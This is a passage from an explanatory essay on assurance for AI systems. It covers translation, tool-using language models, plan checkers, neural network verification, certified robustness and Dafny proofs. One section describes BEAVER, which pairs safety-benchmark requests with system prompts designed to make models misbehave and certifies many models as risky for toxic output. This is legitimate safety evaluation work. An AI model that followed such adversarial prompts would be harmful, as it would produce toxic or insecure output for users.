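Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a statistical argument for the safety of sensing. They propose using independent sensing systems and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them to a standard of one fatality per billion hours. So few hours could be enough because the probabilities of independent errors multiply. If a camera system and a radar-lidar system each make a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000, and the mistakes are independent, both fail in the same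 hour about once in a billion hours. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together, and an unusual object may confuse two networks that learned from similar data.

Waymo also calls its checking layer independent, but it has not published how far that independence extends to the sensors and the list of objects. If the planner and the checker rely on the same list, an object missing from it is missing for both. Proofs about image classifiers typically show only that small changes to a given picture's pixels will not change the answer. Proving that the answer is right would require a formal specification of what, for example, a cyclist looks like.

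## Language, from grammars and knowledge bases to models that call tools

Nobody can fully specify what makes a translation good, just as nobody can fully specify what a cyclist looks like in a camera image. But language, unlike an image, already consists of symbols, and its grammar and vocabulary seem possible to write down. For decades, most builders of language systems tried to do so.

### Machine translation

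In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using six grammar rules and 250 vocabulary items. A US government committee published a sceptical review of the field in 1966, and funding fell sharply as a result. Peter Toma founded SYSTRAN in 1968. The company continued with bigger dictionaries and more rules, and Google used its software until 2007.

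These systems looked up words and applied rules for reordering and inflecting them. Each new language pair or subject area took linguists a lot of work, according to *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022). Statistical translation removed most of that work. A phrase-based system, the dominant kind until about 2016, counts how often phrases correspond in a large collection of human translations. It then searches for the sentence that scores best on estimates of how likely each phrase is as a translation and how natural the whole sentence sounds in the target language. People still designed the stages, but the knowledge of language came from data.

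Neural translation removed the stages too. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a single network trained to translate source sentences directly. Human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in its output than in that of Google's phrase-based system, though the test used only simple, isolated sentences. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) reports a similar reduction of 54%. That comparison also included a phrase-based system with added grammatical information, loosely a hybrid, which ranked between the other two.

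SYSTRAN itself switched to neural translation in 2016. In *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016) tried the company's hand-written rules for splitting text into words. The rules brought no obvious gain, and some made the translations worse. The team kept special handling for Arabic, Chinese and German, and a module that replaces numbers and names with placeholders before translation and restores them afterwards.

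Even that simple rule can go wrong. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so 25 billion becomes 250 units. A network trained only on placeholders learns to turn "[number] billion" into "[number] hundred-million". If the module then copies the number unchanged, 1.4 billion comes out as 140 million.

General models have since overtaken most specialised translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems in the field's main yearly contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and won in 14 language pairs, while human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 and other strong general-purpose systems near the top across 21 pairs. Those rankings deserve some caution because a language model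 scored the translations. In the 2025 contest, the system that automatic metrics ranked first in all but one pair did considerably worse with human annotators.

Machine translation lost little assurance when it moved away from rules. A rule-based translator guarantees that its output follows its rules, but not that the output means the same as the original.

### Cyc and Watson

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense. His team entered statements in a logical language, for example that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. An inference engine could then conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile.

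Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements, according to Scientific American. In the same article, MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling points out that these rules have many exceptions; for example, not everyone loves their children. She thinks turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

Language models learned common sense from text instead. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can tell what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The best entrant in a 2016 contest scored 58%, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model answered about 90% of the original problems correctly. Cyc did not take part in either test, so this isn't a direct comparison, but few developers now try to write common sense into a system by hand.

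IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, was a hybrid of more than 100 techniques. Some components parsed the clue and worked out what type of answer it called for. Others searched a large store of text for candidate answers. Many more scored each candidate, for instance on whether its dates fitted the clue. A learned model then combined the scores into a confidence, which determined whether Watson pressed the buzzer.

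Watson depended less on formal knowledge than its design suggests. Its engineers reported that it could simply look up the answer in a structured database for fewer than 2% of clues. Most of its knowledge was in ordinary text, which a neural network can learn from directly. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a large trivia test, without looking anything up. The best system that was trained for the test and could search Wikipedia scored 68%.

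### Turning questions into queries

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal query that a computer can run. For "Which rivers run through Texas?", the query might select every river whose list of states includes Texas. In early systems, people wrote a grammar that paired words with pieces of logic. Later systems learned the grammar from examples, but usually for one small database. GeoQuery, a standard test for years, had 880 questions about US geography.

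Spider, a harder test from 2018, uses databases that the system has never seen. The best model at its release wrote the right query 12.4% of the time. In 2021 a system called PICARD combined a pretrained language model with a parser that rejects any next word that would make the query invalid, and reached about 75%. Two years later GPT-4 reached 86.6% with well-chosen examples in its prompt and no such parser. (The two later figures count any query that returns the right result, which is usually a more lenient standard.)

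In this field, pretraining replaced the hand-written grammar and then made the validity checker unnecessary for a good score, but it did not replace the database engine that runs the query. The newer hybrids divide the work the same way, with a language model that writes in a formal language and an exact program that executes the output.

### A model that writes code and runs it

Program-aided language models (PAL), a method from 2022, use a model to write a program for a problem and an ordinary Python interpreter to compute the answer. Suppose the problem is "A library has 14 shelves with 37 books each and lends out 129 books. How many are left?" The prompt contains a few solved examples, and the model continues in the same style:

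```
shelves = 14
books_per_shelf = 37
lent_out = 129
answer = shelves * books_per_shelf - lent_out
```

The interpreter runs this and returns 389. The model has to understand the story, but it never does the multiplication.

The first tests of PAL used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% when it reasoned in words and 72.0% with PAL. When the same problems contained much larger numbers, it solved little more than 20% in words and about 61% with PAL. Much of PAL's benefit therefore came from exact arithmetic.

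Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have closed most of this gap on short problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python. Eight months after o3's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools. Code still matters when a task needs more computation than a model can reasonably write out, such as a simulation with a million steps.

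### A model that translates for a solver

Logic-LM, from 2023, passes the reasoning to a logic or constraint solver, a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy a set of conditions. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara give talks on three different days. Ana speaks before Ben, and Ben does not speak last. Must Cara speak last?

The language model declares three variables, A, B and C, each with a different value from 1 to 3. It then writes the clues as A < B and B ≠ 3. To test the conclusion, the solver adds its opposite, C ≠ 3, and looks for a schedule that satisfies all the constraints. No schedule does, because Ana would have to speak on the last day and also before Ben. So Cara must speak last, and the language model translates the result into English.

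If the solver can't read the formulas, Logic-LM returns the error message to the model, which tries again. This repairs faulty syntax but doesn't catch valid formulas that misstate the puzzle. If the model had written A > B for the first clue, the solver would have found a schedule with Ben first, Cara second and Ana last. It would then have answered that Cara need not speak last, which follows from those formulas but is the wrong answer to the puzzle.

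Across five sets of logic problems, Logic-LM did 18.4% better on average than the same models reasoning in words. It raised GPT-4's score from 68% to 80% on one set of deduction problems, and from 35% to 43% on questions from a law school admission test. But on ProntoQA, the simplest set, GPT-4 scored 99% in words and only 83% with the solver, because the model could already do the reasoning and translating the problems for the solver only added a source of error.

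Models have also improved at such puzzles without a solver. On ZebraLogic, a 2025 test of working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, GPT-4o solved about 32% of the puzzles and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, solved 81%. A constraint solver gets them all right once someone has written the clues in formal notation.

### A planner whose proposals a checker accepts or returns

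Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has long argued that language models can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans. In his LLM-Modulo framework (2024), the model proposes a complete plan, then some critics check it for correctness and others for softer matters such as style. If a critic finds a fault, the system describes it in the prompt and the model proposes another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes or the system reaches the maximum number of rounds.

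Planning researchers write tasks in PDDL, the formal language that the Tower of Hanoi robot also used. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates it with a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. We can make the example slightly harder by starting the truck in Lyon, with roads from Lyon to Paris and from Paris to London. The truck can load the package only if both are in the same city, and it can drive between two cities only if a road connects them. The goal is for the package to be in London and off the truck.

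| Round | Proposed plan | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load; drive to London; unload | Step 1 fails: the truck is in Lyon and the package in Paris |
| 2 | Drive to Paris; load; drive to London | Every step is possible, but the package is still on the truck |
| 3 | Drive to Paris; load; drive to London; unload | Accepted |

The checker starts from the initial state, tests each action's conditions and updates the state, then compares the final state with the goal. This takes very little computation, even for a plan with hundreds of steps. VAL, a widely used checker, can check plans for any task written in PDDL.

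Kambhampati's group had already built PlanBench, a set of planning tests. In its main domain, Blocksworld, the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the tasks alone, and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan checker VAL. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 34% chance of success, would have solved 99.8%, so some tasks must have stayed hard for GPT-4 however often it tried. In Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the same actions misleading names, feedback raised GPT-4's success rate to only about 10%. VAL ensured that every accepted plan was valid, but it couldn't supply good plans itself.

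### Planning without a solver in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary language models improved slowly on PlanBench. In September 2024 the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved about 62.5% of the Blocksworld tasks, according to the news site The Decoder. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, an evaluation from Kambhampati's group, then reported that an early version of o1 solved 97.8% of these tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery version, where earlier models had scored below 5%. The group also found that the gains did not hold up well on longer problems or problems with no solution.

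Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks. PlanBench's Blocksworld has at most five blocks, while theirs has up to 477, with some plans longer than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. They also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The planners had 30 minutes for each task.

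| System | Solved with normal names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

So the best reasoning model has caught up with the best classical planners on this benchmark. Familiarity explains some of the result, because Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains even under random names. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the normal names.

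Two other papers report weaker results for language models. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that models planning directly solved none of its Blocksworld tasks with changed names, while its own hybrid solved 74–79%. That hybrid runs on an open model with only 32 billion parameters, so the result mainly suggests that a symbolic planner is a cheap way to make a small model competitive. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, 2026) found that nearly all models scored below 65% on separate planning skills, such as listing every action that is possible in a given state. That work first appeared in early 2025, before GPT-5. Its tasks are also stricter than planning in one way, because a model can write a valid plan, which needs only one possible action at each step, without being able to list them all.

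Results also differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while the best classical planner solved 31. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Running Gemini and the three classical planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested, and keeping any plan that VAL accepted, would solve at least 282 of the 360 tasks, 37 more than Gemini alone. The user would also know which plans were valid.

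The classical planners run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. They are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan and proving that none is shorter. A model's plan comes with no such proof, and VAL checks only that the plan works.

### Whether tool use vindicates neurosymbolic AI

Marcus thinks it does. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he points out that OpenAI has let its models call a Python interpreter since 2023. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton mocked hybrids in 2018, comparing them to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Yet o3 could build a valid crossword grid when it wrote code, while ChatGPT without code produced entries such as "RCRCT".

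Marcus's main evidence comes from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions, more training brought smaller and smaller gains, but tools raised the score sharply. He concludes that pure scaling has reached diminishing returns and that symbolic tools probably account for much of the recent progress.

Later results have weakened the first half of this conclusion. Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 38.6% with them. Four months later, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. By that measure, models without tools trailed by about four months. Grok 4's tools also included web search, and looking up a fact is not symbolic reasoning. Tools still help, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% with search and code.

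Sutton told Nature that the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI. A Python interpreter isn't the kind of built-in knowledge he warned against, since it contains nothing about crosswords or exam questions. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind takes a similar view in The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*. He regards formal systems as tools that people learn to use and expects AI to learn to use them too, so symbols need not be the core of intelligence.

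Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people designed the symbolic structure for the task or the model chose to use a general tool.

| System | What people wrote about the task | What determines when the symbolic part runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based translation | Dictionaries and grammar | The design: always |
| Cyc | Facts and rules | The design: always |
| LLM-Modulo | Actions, their conditions and the goal | The design: for every plan |
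| PAL | A few solved examples | The design: for every problem |
| o3 with Python | Nothing beyond the question | The model |

Marcus's claim that companies build in tool use instead of having models learn it is only partly true of o3. OpenAI gave the model access to Python, but also used reinforcement learning to teach it when to call Python. Even Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a logic solver.

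o3 with Python is a hybrid under a broad definition, and Marcus is right that such hybrids outperform the same models without tools. But the record in language also fits Sutton's prediction fairly well. Learned models replaced grammars, hand-entered common sense and Watson's many specialised components. The symbolic parts that lasted are general programs that execute code, run queries or check plans. Kaelbling thinks the argument is a distraction and says she will use anything that makes her robots better.

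For assurance, the last column of the table matters more than the name. A model that can choose when to run code may answer from memory instead, and then nothing checks the result. LLM-Modulo returns only plans that pass the checker.

### What a solver's answer guarantees

When a language model calls a solver, a sound solver guarantees the answer to the formal problem it received, but that problem may not be the one the user meant. Mistranslation is also a problem in mathematics, but there a community can spend weeks examining one famous statement. A chatbot may translate thousands of new questions every minute, and most users can't read the formulas.

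PAL gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Python doesn't make mistakes in school arithmetic, yet PAL got 28% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so nearly all those errors must have been in the programs the model wrote. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language. The output looked right at first, but one of its errors, according to Scientific American, had the date touching the object, and Cyc's engine would have reasoned validly from that mistranslation.

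Late-2026 models make far fewer such mistakes, and a system can reduce them further. It can have several models translate the question separately and compare the solver's answers, or translate the formulas back into plain English for the user to confirm. Neither method proves that the translation is correct, because the models may all mistranslate an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The guarantee is strongest when the problem is formal from the start. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the tasks were already in PDDL, so VAL could check each plan directly against the original task.

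## Proving properties of the neural network itself

VAL has to check every plan separately, whereas a proof about the network itself covers a whole set of inputs in advance. The usual statement to prove is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) is in S.

Here f is the network, x is a known input, ε limits how far x′ may differ from it, and S is the set of safe outputs. If x is a photo of a stop sign, S could contain every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. They usually measure the difference by the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm).

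### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier must either find an x′ that breaks the rule or prove that there is none. Most verifiers target ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive (on) and 0 otherwise (off). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the search is easy. But if n neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits the 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier with proving that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a −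 c) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Because the inputs might also be fractions, the network also computes a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Proving that the clause and variable outputs can never all be 0 at once proves that no choice of values satisfies the clauses. An exact verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

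### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating limits on what the network can output. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output z = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose z is safe up to 2.5. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and z lies between 0 and 4, which is too loose to prove safety. The true maximum of z is 2. h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2 at once, because h₁ does so only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. Interval bound propagation misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

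The loss of precision compounds with depth. If we leave out the ReLUs and apply the same pair of sums ten times in a row, the true outputs stay within ±32, but the intervals grow to ±1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect when they used intervals for part of a calculation to save memory. Their bounds were off by at most 5.6 for four-layer networks and by up to 792 for a six-layer one.

CROWN, a tighter method, keeps each limit as a formula in the original inputs. If a ReLU's input y lies between −2 and 2, its output is at most y/2 + 1, a straight line above the bend. Adding the lines for both neurons cancels x₂ and gives z ≤ x₁ + 2, so z is at most 3, which is a better limit but still not enough.

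Branch and bound then splits the problem on whether a neuron is on or off. If the first neuron is off, z is h₂, which is at most 2. If it is on, the verifier splits on the second neuron. If both are on, z is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, z is h₁, which is at most 2. These three cases prove the property.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, automates this. The α part adjusts the slope of the straight line below each ReLU to tighten the bounds. The β part builds each on-or-off assumption into the bound calculation, so a GPU can process thousands of cases together. In the worst case, the number of cases still doubles with every neuron, and the tool runs out of time without an answer.

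### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without analysing the weights. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer cannot change for any L2 change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

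where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice p_B is usually taken as 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R.

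Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per certificate and an error level of 0.001, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of relying on a wrong estimate. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, which may still change its answer on a single image. But the network can be any size. The paper's ImageNet system has a 552-million-parameter denoiser, which cleans the noisy copies, and a 305-million-parameter classifier.

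### The 2026 verification competition

The yearly VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools from eleven teams. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are some of them:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem |
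|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles at its target | About 30 seconds on average |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings keep the same label | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The right turn advice throughout a region of flight states | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
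| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label under small pixel changes | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same label when chosen pixels change | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. That 94% is no guide to networks in general, because the competing teams voted on which sets of problems went into the main track, and many of the networks are small or simplified. The transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The sentence classifier works on the numerical output of a separate language model, which the proof does not cover.

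Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the competition recorded no wrong answers from it. Eight other tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A "proved" result from a verifier is therefore weaker evidence than one from Lean. Many of these tools also reason about exact real numbers, although the networks they check run with rounding. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

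### What robustness costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The gap between certified accuracy and clean accuracy, the ordinary score, directly measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring proof. Accuracy under attack lies between the two, because an attack may miss a weakness.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. When it timed out, it had found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out is the network's highest possible accuracy against a perfect attack.

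| Test | Largest change per pixel value | Clean | Under a perfect attack, at most | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 32.4% | 28.4% |

For these networks, incomplete proofs explain at most 7 points of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss comes from training a network that a verifier can handle. Ordinary networks passed 99% on CIFAR-10 years ago. Networks trained only to resist attacks also do much better than the certified ones. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, about twice the certified figure. A network that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 scores about 44% on the same test, so certified accuracy is at least eight years behind accuracy under attack. However, attack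 scores are not guarantees, because a new attacker may succeed, as happened with KataGo.

Another way to get certificates is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. If the top class leads by a margin m, and this margin can shrink by at most K for each unit of change in the image, no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. The bound K is the Lipschitz constant. For an ordinary deep network, multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a uselessly large K, so researchers use layers that never increase distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to 2 billion parameters. Their results and earlier ones, all for L2 changes of up to 36/255 and without extra training images, show steady progress:

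| Test | Year | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 2023 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2025 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using synthetic training images and a larger network, so scale clearly helps certified networks too. But their 57% clean accuracy on ImageNet is still below the roughly 59% that a single AlexNet achieved in 2012, a lag of over 13 years by that measure. The best ordinary networks exceed 90%. The guarantee also covers only L2 changes of up to 36/255, which, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would alter each pixel value by less than one of its 255 brightness levels.

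Smoothing does better on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.5, more than three times the earlier one, its certified accuracy rose from 49% in 2019 to 71% in 2022, when Carlini and colleagues put a ready-made denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier. Assurance there mostly takes extra computation, since each certificate requires thousands of runs of the network. Attack-tested networks still handle much larger changes. By 2023 the best kept about 60% accuracy on ImageNet when every pixel value could change by 4/255, which can add up to an L2 change of about 6.

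### Language models

Proofs about the weights of language models have reached models roughly the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, would keep the same top choice for the next token when the vectors representing the input words varied slightly. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that the top choice would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify this for 20 of the 50. The calculation relies partly on a sampled estimate with a safety factor, so it isn't a complete proof.

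The property is also very weak. The allowed variation was at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so changing even one token puts the input outside the certified region. Verification time also grows quickly with model size. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, checking one sample took about 45 minutes and covered only what the second layer attends to.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) made a GPT-2-sized model easier to verify by replacing one mechanism, which deals with quotation marks, with a short symbolic program. It then proved properties of the result over 1,280 fixed prompts. The paper acknowledges that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

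Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois has worked with much larger models by instead calculating how likely a model is to give an acceptable response to one particular prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In a talk abstract, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars), Singh complains that people often dismiss formal verification as unscalable for such systems.

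BEAVER explores possible responses in order of probability, and a separate program, the oracle, judges each complete one. Suppose it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.3 and bad ones with a total of 0.2. The chance of an acceptable response must be between 0.3 and 0.8, whatever the unexplored responses contain. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this chance is below 0.9 and safe otherwise, so BEAVER can already certify this prompt as risky. Random sampling would need many more runs to establish the same range.

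BEAVER combined requests from safety benchmarks with system prompts designed to make the model misbehave. On 300 prompts that invite toxic text, it certified Llama 3.3 70B as risky on 279 and safe on one. It certified Qwen3-4B as risky on 54 and safe on 142, leaving the rest undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. Other tests covered leaked email addresses and insecure code.

These guarantees hold for models of a useful size, but most of them prove that the models are unsafe. A model that gives a toxic response one time in ten still counts as safe. Responses were limited to 32 tokens (16 for email addresses), and the number of possible responses grows quickly with length. The toxicity oracle is itself a learned classifier, so the proof covers only what that classifier labels toxic. Each certificate covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to a family of prompts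 by sampling from it, which makes the guarantee statistical.

Purely statistical guarantees scale even more easily. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of language models that judge whether a response is safe. The bounds depend more on how much fine-tuning changed the model than on the model's size. But they hold only for new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples, and an attacker will look for cases from elsewhere. Guarantees for single replies also weaken over long conversations. If we know only that each reply is safe with probability 99%, multiplying gives a 61% probability that 50 replies are all safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar stages of a conversation and tracking how the safety margin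 changes between turns.

### Learned certificates for small controllers

Proofs about neural networks work best for controllers, which read a machine's state (such as a drone's position and speed) and output a command. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller lowers V at every step, the machine settles at the target.

Suppose x is a drone's height error in metres, u is the network's command, and the next error is x + u. If a verifier proves that u always lies between −0.1x and −0.9x, the next error is between 0.1x and 0.9x. V = x² then falls by at least 19% per step, and after ten steps the error is at most 35% of its starting value. This guarantee holds for every starting height in the verified range, whereas local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one known input.

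A barrier function defines a set of states. The verifier proves that the set contains no unsafe state and that the controller never takes the machine out of it. A machine that starts in the set therefore stays safe for as long as it runs.

For complicated machines, people rarely know a suitable function, so they train a second network to serve as one. If the learned function fails the conditions at some state, the verifier can find that state and return it as a new training example. The learned function is a certificate, like the route planner's list of distances.

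VNN-COMP's barrier-type problems cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the whole range of states into small regions. The proof still depends on a model of how the machine moves. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small network trained to imitate the physics, so the guarantee doesn't cover a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

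Cameras make this harder because the network receives an image instead of the state. One benchmark, for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, replaces the camera with a generative network that takes the aircraft's position and heading and generates the view. The verifier can then prove a limit on the steering for every position in a region. This is much more useful than proving robustness to pixel changes, but it holds only for views the generator can produce.

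### Compute or a property worth proving

Proofs about the weights do not seem to be closing the gap to frontier models. VNN-COMP added VGG-16 in 2022, and it was still the competition's largest network in 2026, while frontier models had changed greatly. Verifiers have improved a lot on small networks, and Vibecheck suggests that AI will speed up their development. The methods that work on networks with billions of parameters either treat the network as a black box, as smoothing and BEAVER do, or restrict its design in ways that greatly reduce accuracy.

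More computation would help where engineers already know what to prove. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, verification timed out after 1,000 seconds for 14% of the images. Certifying a controller with 20 state variables instead of six would also be useful. Good properties are easiest to state when the inputs are physical quantities. For instance, Collins Aerospace contributed a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last, and a verifier can prove that the estimate moves in the right direction as a sensor reading changes. Aviation authorities might accept such a proof as evidence.

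For language models, the main obstacle is specifying what to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that covers every prompt. Even with unlimited computing power, Zhang and colleagues could certify at most the 45 of their 50 inputs that withstood attack, and the result would not cover a prompt with one different word. Developers can more easily specify what a particular program or action must do and check each output against that specification, which doesn't limit the network's size.

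## Software written by AI with machine-checked proofs

It is easier to prove things about a program than about a network's weights, because each line of code has a defined effect that a verifier can follow. A proof's guarantee doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, just as Rizkallah's route checker works with any path-finding program. For decades few people used such proofs, because they took so much expert labour. AI has greatly reduced the work of proving, but it has helped less with deciding what to prove.

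### What a verifier checks

This function finds the largest number in a list. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant m in a
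  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the function runs. Here the list must not be empty. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes. Here m must be in the list, and no number in the list can be larger than m. The precondition and postcondition together form the specification.

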